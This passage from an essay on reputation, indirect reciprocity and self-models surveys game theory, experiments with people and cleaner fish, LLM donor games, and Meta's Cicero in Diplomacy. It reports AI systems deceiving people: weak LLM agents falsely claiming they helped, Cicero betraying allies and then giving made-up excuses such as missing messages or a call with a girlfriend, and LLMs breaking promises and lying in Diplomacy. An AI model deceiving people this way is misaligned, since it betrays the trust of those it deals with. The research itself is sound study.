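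If Anna had helped Ben, she would have lost 1 point and then gained 10. Her strategy ignores her own score, which matters only when someone else decides whether to help her. She therefore harms herself by punishing Ben, and her strategy gives her no way to foresee this.

Carla may not know Anna's score. If she knows it with probability *q*, and otherwise gives Anna the benefit of the doubt, then refusing Ben saves Anna *c* and costs her *qb* on average. Helping him is better for her if

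q > c/b,

which here means a chance of more than one in ten. Nowak and Sigmund derived the same condition for a simplified game in which a score records only a player's last decision. Unless *q* exceeds *c/b*, players who help only those with good scores cannot hold out against defectors, who never help. They also need to play more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average. With Anna's numbers, that is about 1.2 rounds if everyone knows all the scores, and 3 rounds if each player knows only a fifth of them.

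In one simulation with 100 players and the same ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain, the strategy *k* = 0 had displaced all others after 166 generations. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, cooperation rose and fell. Players who helped everybody spread by chance among the more discriminating players, defectors then exploited them, and discriminating players eventually drove out the defectors.

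### Should a player watch its own score?

Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that take the donor's own score into account. An "AND" player helps if the recipient's score is high enough and its own is still low, since it gains little from a reputation better than it needs. An "OR" player helps if either is true, which lets it repair a bad reputation by helping anyone. When everybody knew all the scores, donors helped in 55% of encounters in the AND simulation and 70% in the OR simulation. When only some players saw each decision, players with the most common AND strategy kept helping until their score reached 4 instead of 1, because many of their good deeds went unnoticed.

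In a population whose members looked only at their own scores, players helped in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. Nobody checked the recipient's score, so having a good one didn't bring any help. But in 2001 Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein showed that such players could invade a population that did check recipients' scores. One of these players would help Ben when she needed to raise her own score and refuse Carla when she didn't. She would rely on other people to judge recipients, and would lose her advantage if they all copied her.

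Anna's difficulty comes from a scoring rule that treats her refusal of Ben like any other refusal. Under a standing rule, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, a player loses good standing only by refusing someone in good standing, so Anna can refuse Ben and keep her reputation. *A tale of two defectors* shows that image scoring cannot sustain cooperation once players make errors, whereas standing can. However, standing requires observers to know whom Anna refused as well as that she refused.

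Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation going despite errors. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts, they found eight, now known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, a good player who refuses to help a bad one keeps a good reputation. The norms differ in other ways, such as whether helping a bad player also counts as good.

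The table shows, in bits, how much a donor has to know about itself to follow each rule. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Rule | The donor helps if | Bits about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | the recipient's score is high enough | 0 |
| Own score only | its own score is too low | 1 |
| AND and OR strategies | the two conditions above both hold (AND), or either does (OR) | 1 |
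| Six of the leading eight, including a simple form of standing | the recipient is good | 0 |
| The other two of the leading eight | the recipient is good or the donor itself is bad | 1 |

These figures assume that a public record supplies the scores. A player that has to keep count itself needs more memory. A score between −5 and +5 has eleven possible values, so storing it takes four bits. Six of the leading eight also judge a donor partly by its previous standing, so a player would need to store that standing, which takes one bit, to work out its new one.

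None of this is much of a self-model, and under the better norms a player often doesn't need even the single bit. A self-interested player has good reason to watch its own score under image scoring, but under simple standing Anna can keep a good reputation just by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones.

### When observers disagree

According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa's work assumes a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour and assigns each player one public reputation. In most villages, people form their own opinions from what they see and hear. Nowak and Sigmund tried a version in which only the recipient and about ten random onlookers updated their view of each donor. On average, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population with 20 players, 47% with 50 and 18% with 100.

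Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight strategies when opinions are private and observers sometimes make mistakes about what they see. Most of the eight were no longer stable, and even when one evolved, cooperation could drop considerably.

One mistaken opinion can lead to others. Suppose Carla correctly thinks Ben is bad, while Dev has misheard a story and thinks Ben is good. When Anna refuses to help Ben, Carla approves, but Dev decides that Anna is bad. If Carla later helps Anna, under some norms Dev will think worse of Carla too. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how a population may split into groups that barely cooperate with one another. It also finds that opinions with more grades than "good" and "bad" can restore stability.

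In a village of 100, Anna's reputation now consists of 99 opinions rather than a single score, and storing them would take 99 bits even if each were just "good" or "bad". To predict how refusing Ben would change them, she would also need to know who will hear about it and what each of those people thinks of Ben. Her predictions of these opinions are real metaperceptions, though first-order theory of mind is enough to make them.

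Anna may need much less. If her next donor is a random villager, she only needs to know what share of the village thinks well of her. Kenny and DePaulo's studies suggest that people, too, know this kind of average better than they know individual opinions. The average would be insufficient only if Anna could choose whom to approach, or if she mostly met Dev.

Private opinions also make it unclear how to apply the two norms that tell a donor to consider its own standing, because the donor's standing now depends on whose opinion is used. If Anna uses her own opinion of herself, she may start helping everyone in order to repair a reputation that only she considers damaged.

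### People whose scores are public half the time

The results of two early experiments with people were compatible with image scoring, according to Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*. However, if everyone's score is public, helping someone with a good score may be a way to reward that person or to improve the donor's own score.

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) separated the two motives in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16. A donor who helped lost 6 points, and the recipient gained 15. A player's score was the number of times she had helped in her last five decisions as a donor. Half of the students had public scores for the first 40 rounds and the other half for the last 40, and everyone knew this in advance. The table shows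 how often donors helped.

| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's score private | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when others would see their score as when it was private. Donors with private scores were still more likely to help recipients with better public scores, even though helping could not improve their own reputation. Some may have wanted to impress the experimenters, who could see every decision.

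The most profitable score was 4 out of 5. It earned an average of 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect score, which took more points to maintain. Four was also the most common score among donors whose scores were public. These donors helped more when their score fell below 4 and less when it rose above 4. Donors whose scores were private didn't adjust their helping this way, and their most common score was 0.

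Some students attended mainly to their own reputations and others to their partners'. Twenty of the 80 helped only while their scores were public, and 12 of those 20 paid no clear attention to recipients' scores. Those 12 were the kind of player that Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted. Students who responded strongly to having a public score and ignored other people's scores earned 1.23 times their session's average. Those who rewarded good scores but responded little or not at all to having a public score of their own earned 0.69 times the average.

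These students used information about their own conduct to choose what to do, so they had a self-model in the broad sense, though a very small one that the computer displayed for them. They might have learned by trial and error to keep their score at 4, but habit alone would not explain why helping fell in the last two rounds, almost entirely among students who responded strongly to having a public score. They seem to have realised that their scores would soon be useless. To realise this, they had to think about how others would use the score, but not about what anyone thought they were like.

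### Fish that behave better in front of customers

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish. They prefer to eat the client's mucus, which harms the client, and other clients are often close enough to see them do it. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2006) found that clients preferred a cleaner they had seen cooperating to one whose behaviour they had not seen, and that cleaners learned to cooperate more when bystanders' choices depended on it.

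Laboratory tests of this audience effect replace the clients with plastic plates. In the version that *Sex differences in the cognitive abilities of a sex-changing fish species* describes, each plate holds mashed prawn, which the cleaners prefer, and fish flakes. If the cleaner eats prawn from one plate, the experimenters remove both plates, as if a client had fled and a bystander had followed. The cleaner therefore does best by eating the flakes first.

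A plate can't form an opinion of the fish, so a cleaner that behaves well in front of one has learned what happens when it eats prawn. Wild cleaners could learn about real clients in the same way, since they meet enough of them to get plenty of practice. This is the direct learning of *V(a)* that was raised at the start as a problem for the social argument.

Cleaners can also exploit their audience. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, describe individuals that stroke small local clients, which draws larger fish close enough to bite. An injection of the stress hormone cortisol can produce the same pattern, so the behaviour may not depend on any thought about what the larger fish believes, even though it looks like a plan to create a false impression.

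Cleaner fish also seem to pass the mirror test. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) put a brown mark on the throats of 14 fish. All 14 scraped their throats on a surface, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks didn't have this effect, presumably because they don't look like parasites. In a later study, *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all ten fish passed.

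The dispute began with an experiment on four cleaner fish, reported in *If a fish can pass the mark test*. The paper argues that the fish were not reacting automatically to anything that looks like a parasite, because cleaners bite parasites and would have bitten the mirror. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* objects that fish have no hands to touch a mark with, and that scraping counts as self-inspection only on a generous reading. It adds that it was hard to tell whether the fish were looking at themselves or just spending time near the mirror. The later experiments answer part of this objection, since fish did not scrape when they saw the same mark on another fish.

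The near-perfect scores are striking because only about 30–40% of great apes, elephants and magpies pass, according to *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. The cleaners' higher scores may not reflect greater self-awareness, since they find food by spotting brown specks on skin. If cleaners do recognise themselves, that is evidence against the hypothesis that self-awareness evolved only once, in the common ancestor of the great apes. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) call this the "Big Bang" hypothesis in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*.

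It is doubtful that cleaners recognise themselves because clients are always judging them, since many chimpanzees pass the mirror test but seem indifferent to their reputations. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* distinguishes private self-awareness, which the mark test does not settle, from "public" self-awareness, meaning attention to aspects of oneself that others can observe. But a fish could attend to its throat, which others can see, without knowing that any of them do. No experiment has yet shown that a cleaner connects the fish in the mirror with the fish that clients avoid.

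### Language models that gossip

An early test of indirect reciprocity in language models gave them almost no information about their own reputations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play 12 rounds of a donor game. The half with the most resources survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors', for ten generations. Before each donation, the donor saw its own name, strategy and resources, and a short history of what the recipient and the recipient's earlier partners had given, but not its own record of giving.

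Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three of five runs, while those built on GPT-4o became less so. A typical late strategy from the Claude agents was to give 62% at first, then base each gift mainly on what the recipient had last given. It did not take the agent's own past generosity into account. The high opening gift might have been an attempt to make a good impression, but it could also have come from imitating successful agents. New agents might also have tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they read. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that Vallinder and Hughes could not exclude this last possibility.

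In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), each of 20 agents stored its opinions of the others and a "self-reputation", which was meant to represent how others saw it. Both consisted of a description in words and a number from −1 to 1. Agents could gossip and choose whom to deal with in future. In a prisoner's dilemma, they ended up cooperating 93% of the time with the full system, 90% without gossip, 46% without reputations and 9% without either.

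This doesn't show that self-reputation helped, because the version without reputations also removed the agents' opinions of others. Knowing whom to avoid could account for the whole benefit. The self-reputation was also an odd kind of metaperception, because an agent updated it from a description of its own personality, its latest encounter and its previous self-reputation, without hearing what others had said about it. The agent worked out how others saw it largely from how it saw itself, as many people do.

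The best evidence that language models attend to their own reputations comes from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each agent was told to maximise its own long-term reward, and no two agents met twice. After each donation decision, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped in a game with no fixed end.

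| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

When the game had a known last round, the first four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, mostly refused to help, even with gossip. They also tended to help less when future rewards counted for less. Cooperative agents wrote in their reflections that helping would build a good reputation and encourage others to help them. These explanations could be confabulations, as people's often are, but they are more believable because the agents' behaviour changed with the value of a reputation, much as the Zurich students' did.

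In a version of the game where donors could report on themselves, weaker models sometimes tried to manage their reputations dishonestly by refusing to help and then claiming they had helped. This reduced their own long-term rewards. Stronger reasoning models mostly helped and told the truth.

How an agent should protect its reputation also depends on who is judging. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested how 21 language models judged people who had helped or refused to help. The models largely agreed that it was good to help someone with a good reputation, but differed about helping someone with a bad one. Anna would therefore need to know who is judging her when she decides whether to help someone with a bad reputation.

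### A lasting self, or only a lasting name?

Suppose someone replaces the program behind Player 3 every night, and each new program receives the account and the public record. The other players will treat it according to what its predecessors did, because they attach the reputation to the name. It can protect its inherited reputation by reading one line of the record, even if it has no memory and no model of what sort of agent it is.

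Halfway through, the Zurich students' scores became public or private, and most of the students changed how often they helped, even though their memories and characters were the same as before.

Reputation scores need names that players can't discard. If Ben could return under a new name, his score would go from −1 back to 0, and everyone using *k* = 0 would help him again. The software agents in *Tempting the Agent* could escape a bad score the same way.

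Without a public record, a player has to remember more. Anna must recall what she did and who saw it, and recognise when gossip is about her. That takes de se representation and a memory of her own actions, though a diary could supply the memory. Zhu and colleagues' agents saved reflections from round to round, but these were not the main source of the agents' cooperation. Removing the reflections hurt some weaker models, though even then the agents still had the public gossip and a record of their own encounters.

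An integrated self-model would be more useful if one reputation followed Anna everywhere, so that being unkind to Ben could lose her a job as well as a favour. Real reputations are often narrower. Ren and colleagues point out that a good parent may be a bad colleague, and their system labels each reputation with the situation and role it applies to.

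## Cicero, the program that negotiated in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Every turn begins with private one-to-one conversations, so a player can have a different reputation with each of the six rivals. Then all the players reveal their orders at the same moment, and none of their promises are binding. Equal forces block each other, so a player often has to persuade a rival to support an attack with one of their units.

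Meta's Cicero was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that it played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Nobody had told the other players that a program was in their game, and only one voiced a suspicion, in a chat after playing.

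### From plan to message

Cicero produced each message in four steps:

1. A planner predicted what every other player would do and chose Cicero's own orders.
2. Cicero combined these with the orders it hoped the other player would give. Bakhtin and colleagues call the combination an intent.
3. A language model wrote several messages to fit the intent.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or seemed likely to damage the plan.

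For example, if the intent was for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, the language model might generate a message requesting Austria's support there. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message.

The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. These messages weren't labeled with intents, so the team trained another model to infer which orders each message implied. They left out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied, so that the language model would learn to match messages with the orders they described. They also had Cicero base its messages on the orders it actually planned to give, which made it easier for allies to coordinate with it but risked telling enemies where it would attack.

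Cicero planned only its orders for the current turn. For later turns, it took its intended moves from a model that imitated human players. Its promises to an ally about next spring were therefore based on what a person in its position might do, not on a plan of its own.

### Predicting people who may break their word

A program could predict people simply by imitating past games, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that such predictions were easily misled by accidental links between what players said and what they did. Cicero's planning method, piKL, also considered what would benefit each player. It assumed that player *i* wanted to maximise

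U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_i is the player's policy, which gives a probability to each set of orders the player might choose, π_−i is everyone else's policies, and u_i is the player's expected score. The anchor policy, τ_i, is a prediction of what a human would do in the player's place, based on the board and the conversation. D_KL measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor policy, and λ sets how much this departure counts. The larger λ is, the more closely the player follows what the conversation suggests, rather than doing whatever gives the highest expected score.

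In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and began to withdraw too. In an alternative version, England replied that it could not trust France. Cicero then estimated about a 90% chance that England would attack, and kept its armies on the coast. England's reply expressed an opinion of France, which Cicero used only to predict England's next move.

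### A separate picture of itself for each rival

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria. France has not seen this conversation, so Cicero should not predict that France will prepare for the move. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why Cicero did not simply calculate one set of policies for all seven players.

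Cicero predicted its rivals' behaviour one at a time. For Austria, for example, it started with an anchor policy for Austria and another for itself, both based on what the two had said to each other. It then adjusted each policy in response to the other over 256 rounds. For the remaining five players, it used a model that needed less computation and did not take conversations as input. It kept the resulting prediction of Austria's behaviour, then repeated the process for France.

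Cicero therefore had six policies for itself, one for each conversation partner. The policy for Austria represented what Austria could reasonably expect Italy to do, given what Austria had heard. This is a simple metaperception, though Cicero inferred it from the conversation and the incentives, and Austria might actually have expected something else.

Cicero also allowed for Austria's uncertainty about how trustworthy Italy was. In these calculations, it used six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3 for each player, including itself. Brown and colleagues explain that the values for Cicero represent the other players' uncertainty about what type of player it is.

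It then chose its real orders by a different rule. It combined its predictions of all six rivals and picked the action *a* with the highest value of

u_i(a, π_−i) + 0.003 · log τ_i(a).

The second term favoured actions that fitted Cicero's conversations, but only weakly. To see how weakly, suppose that Italy has promised not to attack Austria. The anchor policy gives a 90% chance that Italy will keep its word, and attacking would raise Italy's expected score by one percentage point, or 0.01. For a given λ, the probability that Italy attacks is proportional to

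τ(attack) · exp(0.01 / λ).

This gives about a 10% chance of attack when λ is 0.3 and nearly 100% when it is 0.001. The average over the six values is 39%, ignoring some adjustments that Cicero made for uncertain positions and the opening turn. So when Cicero predicts Austria's behaviour, it assumes that Austria is facing an Italy with a 61% chance of keeping its promise. But under the rule for real orders, attacking scores 0.01 + 0.003 · log 0.1 = 0.003 and keeping the promise scores slightly less than zero, so Cicero will certainly attack.

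### Messages that protect the difference

Cicero also used the gap between its plan and others' expectations to choose what to say. After writing eight possible messages to Austria, it could predict how each would change Austria's orders and how well its own plan would then work. If the predicted results differed enough, it discarded the three worst messages. The calculation assumed that Austria would not know the real plan and so could not respond to it. The team set the required difference so that this filter would apply about 15% of the time. In a test, experts who had a preference chose a message that had passed the filter over a rejected one 62% of the time.

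Callaghan and colleagues' artificial learner compared what it had learned with what its teacher seemed to think it had learned, and corrected her. Cicero made a similar comparison, but an enemy could benefit from knowing its plans, so it sometimes had reason not to correct a mistaken belief about them.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes the result in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero was about to betray someone, its possible messages were honest about the plan, so the filter rejected all of them and Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it often apologised and claimed not to have seen the player's message in time. Players frequently accepted this and kept cooperating, unless Cicero had already used the same excuse on them.

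The excuse was a false statement about Cicero's past. Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked it up from human players, who often say this after a silence. If so, Cicero could give a convincing account of its behaviour without consulting any record of why it had acted that way, like the people who explained choices they had never made.

Whether this makes Cicero dishonest depends on how one defines dishonesty. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke to. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that the team aimed for honesty, but still classifies the system as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe. In 2024 Peter Park and colleagues pointed to a game in which Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to protect England there.

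### Expected moves, without a character

Cicero had a self-model in the broad sense, because it represented its own likely behaviour and used this to choose its orders and messages. The software specified which country it controlled, so it did not have to work out which player it was. Like the program in the loan game, it could rely on a fixed pointer.

Cicero's self-model was not integrated. Each of the six policies described what Cicero might do that turn, from one rival's point of view. None described Cicero as loyal, aggressive or quick to forgive, and Cicero recalculated them as the conversations went on. Cicero did use the same planned orders in all its conversations, which gave them some unity, but it replaced those orders each time it made a new plan.

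Keeping the policies separate also had an advantage. If Cicero had predicted France's behaviour from everything it knew about itself, it would have assumed France knew about its secret talks with Austria. An agent with an integrated self-model would still need to track which parts of it each rival could see.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect relationships over the whole game. Past betrayals could still influence its predictions, because the anchor policy used earlier messages and recent moves. But Cicero could not choose to keep a disadvantageous promise now so that England would trust it for the next three years.

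Cicero had even less information about itself outside the game. People chat about their lives while they play, and the language model had learned to do the same, even though it had no life to describe. The team tried to prevent this by blocking about a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but some of these messages still got through. Park and colleagues report that after a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

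### Games against people who knew

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Cicero's success came from communication. They first had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with three of the seven able to send messages in each game. The best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which was not clearly different from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, the other four copies in each game could not negotiate, so the result is weak evidence about the value of talking to people.

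Two to four people then played against several copies of Cicero in each of 24 games, and Cicero won 20. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. During it, they marked their own lies and any message they thought was a lie. A program compared what players said with their orders before and after the conversation.

| | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
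|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient marked as lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | – |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | – | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

People suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from one another, although it seemed to break fewer commitments than they did. They also lied to it more. Wongkamjan and colleagues reported lies to Cicero as 3.7% of all the messages people sent, and lies to other people as 0.6% of that same total. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another, so the table divides each number of lies by the messages sent to that kind of player. This makes the difference smaller, but it is still large.

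The figures on broken commitments are rough, since only about half of those the program flagged were real. It also missed broken promises that were more general, such as a promise to be allies. If Cicero broke more of these, people could have been right to distrust it. But they were poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five of the 45 that other people told them.

Unlike players in the 2022 league, these players also knew in advance that they would face a program. They became fairly good at telling which players were Cicero, even in their first game. Some may have distrusted its messages because a machine had written them, or felt freer to lie to something that would not be hurt. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. If so, their view of Cicero's character changed how they treated it. Cicero could represent that view only through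 its effect on their next moves.

The persuasion figures are more reliable, because about four in five of the successes the program flagged were real. Cicero made about as many suggestions per message as people did, but changed the recipient's orders about half as often.

### General-purpose models at the board

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary language models could play the full game without either. The software described the board in words, listed the legal moves and let the models negotiate. After each round of talks, each model summarised the round in a private diary, recorded its goals and rated every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

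This gave the models a record of relationships that they carried from turn to turn, which Cicero lacked. But the record covered only a model's view of the others, and the instructions did not call for an estimate of how the others viewed it.

The rating a model gave another player often differed from the rating it received. GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in over 40% of its relationships, while Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one in about 40%. For Kimi K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek, the two ratings matched 60–70% of the time. This does not show that those three could predict how others saw them, since two countries at war will usually rate each other as enemies without either predicting the other's view. As models gained territory, they increasingly labelled everyone an enemy while the others' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral, so assuming that ratings were mutual would have led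 to the most errors when a model was winning.

The models were much less reliable than Cicero seemed to be. In a study of four models, they broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average, and most of their promises to support another power's units. However, Duffy and colleagues used another language model to judge what counted as a promise and whether the player had kept it. The game also rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes.

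Good relationships did not always bring victory. OpenAI's o3 stayed on better terms with its rivals than Kimi K2 did, even when it had a large army, but it scored only slightly higher when they could negotiate (0.65 points, p = .79). Without negotiation, it led by 3.1 points (p = .02). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have held back from taking territory from friendly players. If they are right, a good reputation can put a player at a disadvantage when the player also tries to live up to it.

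In another test, a model playing Turkey had to win over the other six powers, which all considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Apologizing seems to require some idea of how the person you wronged sees you, but the model's instructions already included the fact that everyone was against Turkey and which approach to use. The other six powers were all copies of one small model, Mistral Small, so the ranking of approaches may not hold with other players.

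Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people negotiate in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. In human games, players who discussed specific moves or built rapport tended to gain more supply centres. Three fairly small models then wrote replies at 1,000 points taken from such games. All three fell short of people in expressing personal thoughts and in reassuring the other player, and training on successful human messages did not close these gaps. A model could learn to write "I'm nervous about Russia" without a self-model, so the shortfall in personal thoughts need not come from lacking one. The experiment also did not test whether such messages would have won games.

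*Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to model players' perceptions. Its agents try to capture how emotions and perceptions bias people's choice of allies, and adapt their own play accordingly.

### What did Cicero lack?

Cicero's victories show that an agent can beat people at a game of negotiation without an integrated self-model. They are weaker evidence that its six pictures of itself were the reason it won, because nobody has reported how well it would have played without them. The games between copies also suggest that much of its strength lay in tactics, which can make up for mediocre diplomacy if they are good enough.

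One could reply that Cicero won despite lacking a self-model, and that this lack explains why it was weak at persuasion. A person who knows that she is known for treachery can joke about it, explain herself or make a sacrifice to win back trust. Cicero could apologise, but it could not plan to repair its reputation over several turns.

I think this reply is partly right but mistaken about what Cicero lacked. To win back England's trust, Cicero would have needed a lasting estimate of how much England trusted it and a way to predict how its current choices would change that trust. It could have kept a separate estimate for each of its six rivals without having a single picture of itself. A single picture would have helped mainly if the rivals shared information about Cicero, so that it would also lose Germany's trust by betraying England.

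The persuasion gap could also have simpler causes. People knew a program was playing. Cicero's language model was small, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the program's intents gave it little control over asking questions or explaining its actions. To separate these causes, an experimenter could give one version of Cicero a lasting record of how much each rival trusts it, give another the same record merged into a single reputation, and have both play people who could not tell which version they faced. If the first version closed the gap, persuasion in Diplomacy would require lasting metaperceptions but not an integrated self-model.

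## Negotiators and persuaders whose success depends on being believed

Cicero gained from a promise only when a rival believed it, and people suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected one another. Economists describe a speaker's credibility as the probability the listener assigns to the speaker being honest. A speaker who wants to be believed has to keep track of that probability.

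### Credibility as a single number

Suppose a client thinks that her new financial adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. She assumes that an honest adviser always tells the truth, and that a dishonest one tells it 60% of the time to seem honest. Write *p* for her probability that he is honest and *t* for how often she thinks a dishonest adviser tells the truth. After he says something that turns out to be true, her new probability is

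p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) · t) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625.

A second true statement raises *p* to 0.735, and a fifth to 0.928. One exposed lie drops *p* to zero, because an honest adviser would never have lied. The adviser can't recover by telling the truth afterwards, since the formula always gives zero when *p* is zero.

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) uses the same kind of calculation to explain why a company might fight competitors to build a reputation for toughness. In the paper's game, a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. A competitor gets nothing by staying out, gains *b* if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and loses 1 − *b* if the monopolist fights. An ordinary monopolist loses 1 by fighting and nothing by giving way, so it will give way to the last competitor because there are no others left to deter. The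 second-to-last competitor can work this out and enters too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect a real company to fight early on.

The result changes if competitors think there is a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. If that chance is 10% and *b* = 0.5, every competitor stays out except perhaps the last three. The first of those three enters, and an ordinary monopolist fights it a third of the time. If the monopolist fights, competitors raise their estimate of the chance that it enjoys fighting to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25. If it ever gives way, their estimate falls to zero permanently.

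To play well, the monopolist needs to know this probability and how many competitors are still to come. The probability is a second-order metaperception, because the competitors' belief is about what the monopolist wants. But everyone sees every move, so the monopolist can calculate it from the record, much as a player in a helping game can look up its image score. Kreps and Wilson warn that in most such games no single probability sums up everything relevant about past play.

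The adviser doesn't need to know much about himself either. He has to know whether his next statement is true and what he would gain by lying, but not whether he is generous or careless. He will find *t* harder to know, because it is a fact about his client. If she thinks dishonest advisers tell the truth 90% of the time, his first true statement raises her probability that he is honest only from 0.5 to 0.526. He could badly overestimate his credibility by misjudging what she thinks, even if he is right about himself.

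*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers when a speaker should sacrifice credibility. People earn credibility by reliably providing accurate information or useful services, and they can sometimes gain more by exploiting it than by keeping it. Suppose a dishonest adviser earns 2 coins for each visit while his client trusts him, and has one chance to make 9 coins from a lie that she will later discover. He tells the truth if ten visits remain, because the lie would cost him 20 coins in fees, but he lies if four remain, because he would lose only 8.

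### Believing one's own pitch

In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that liars are at a disadvantage when they know they are lying, because they may look nervous or hesitate while keeping their story straight. People who believe their own exaggerations don't show these signs. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who deceive themselves in ways that help them persuade others. If so, dealing with other people gave our ancestors a reason to model themselves, but also made some errors in those models useful.

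Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether expecting to persuade others makes people more confident. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test and competed in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in brief face-to-face meetings that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. Those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%, and the others averaged 57.8%. The correct average was 50%, since half of each group is in the top two.

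This difference was only just significant (p = .049), and it is no longer significant if one person in the comparison group, who gave themselves a 5% chance, is excluded. However, a repeat with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The researchers also tested whether confidence persuades. Before meeting the employers, contestants each received a hint, with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, about whether they were in the top two. Luck therefore made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well. Contestants then told each employer, in one sentence, their chance of being in the top two. Employers' estimates rose by about 0.32 points for every extra percentage point of private confidence. Private confidence still helped after the researchers controlled for the number contestants stated, so some of it probably showed in their manner.

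A person can deceive himself by avoiding finding out the truth, so he doesn't have to know it and also hide it from himself. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others sought information about their own performance in a way that made good news more likely. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

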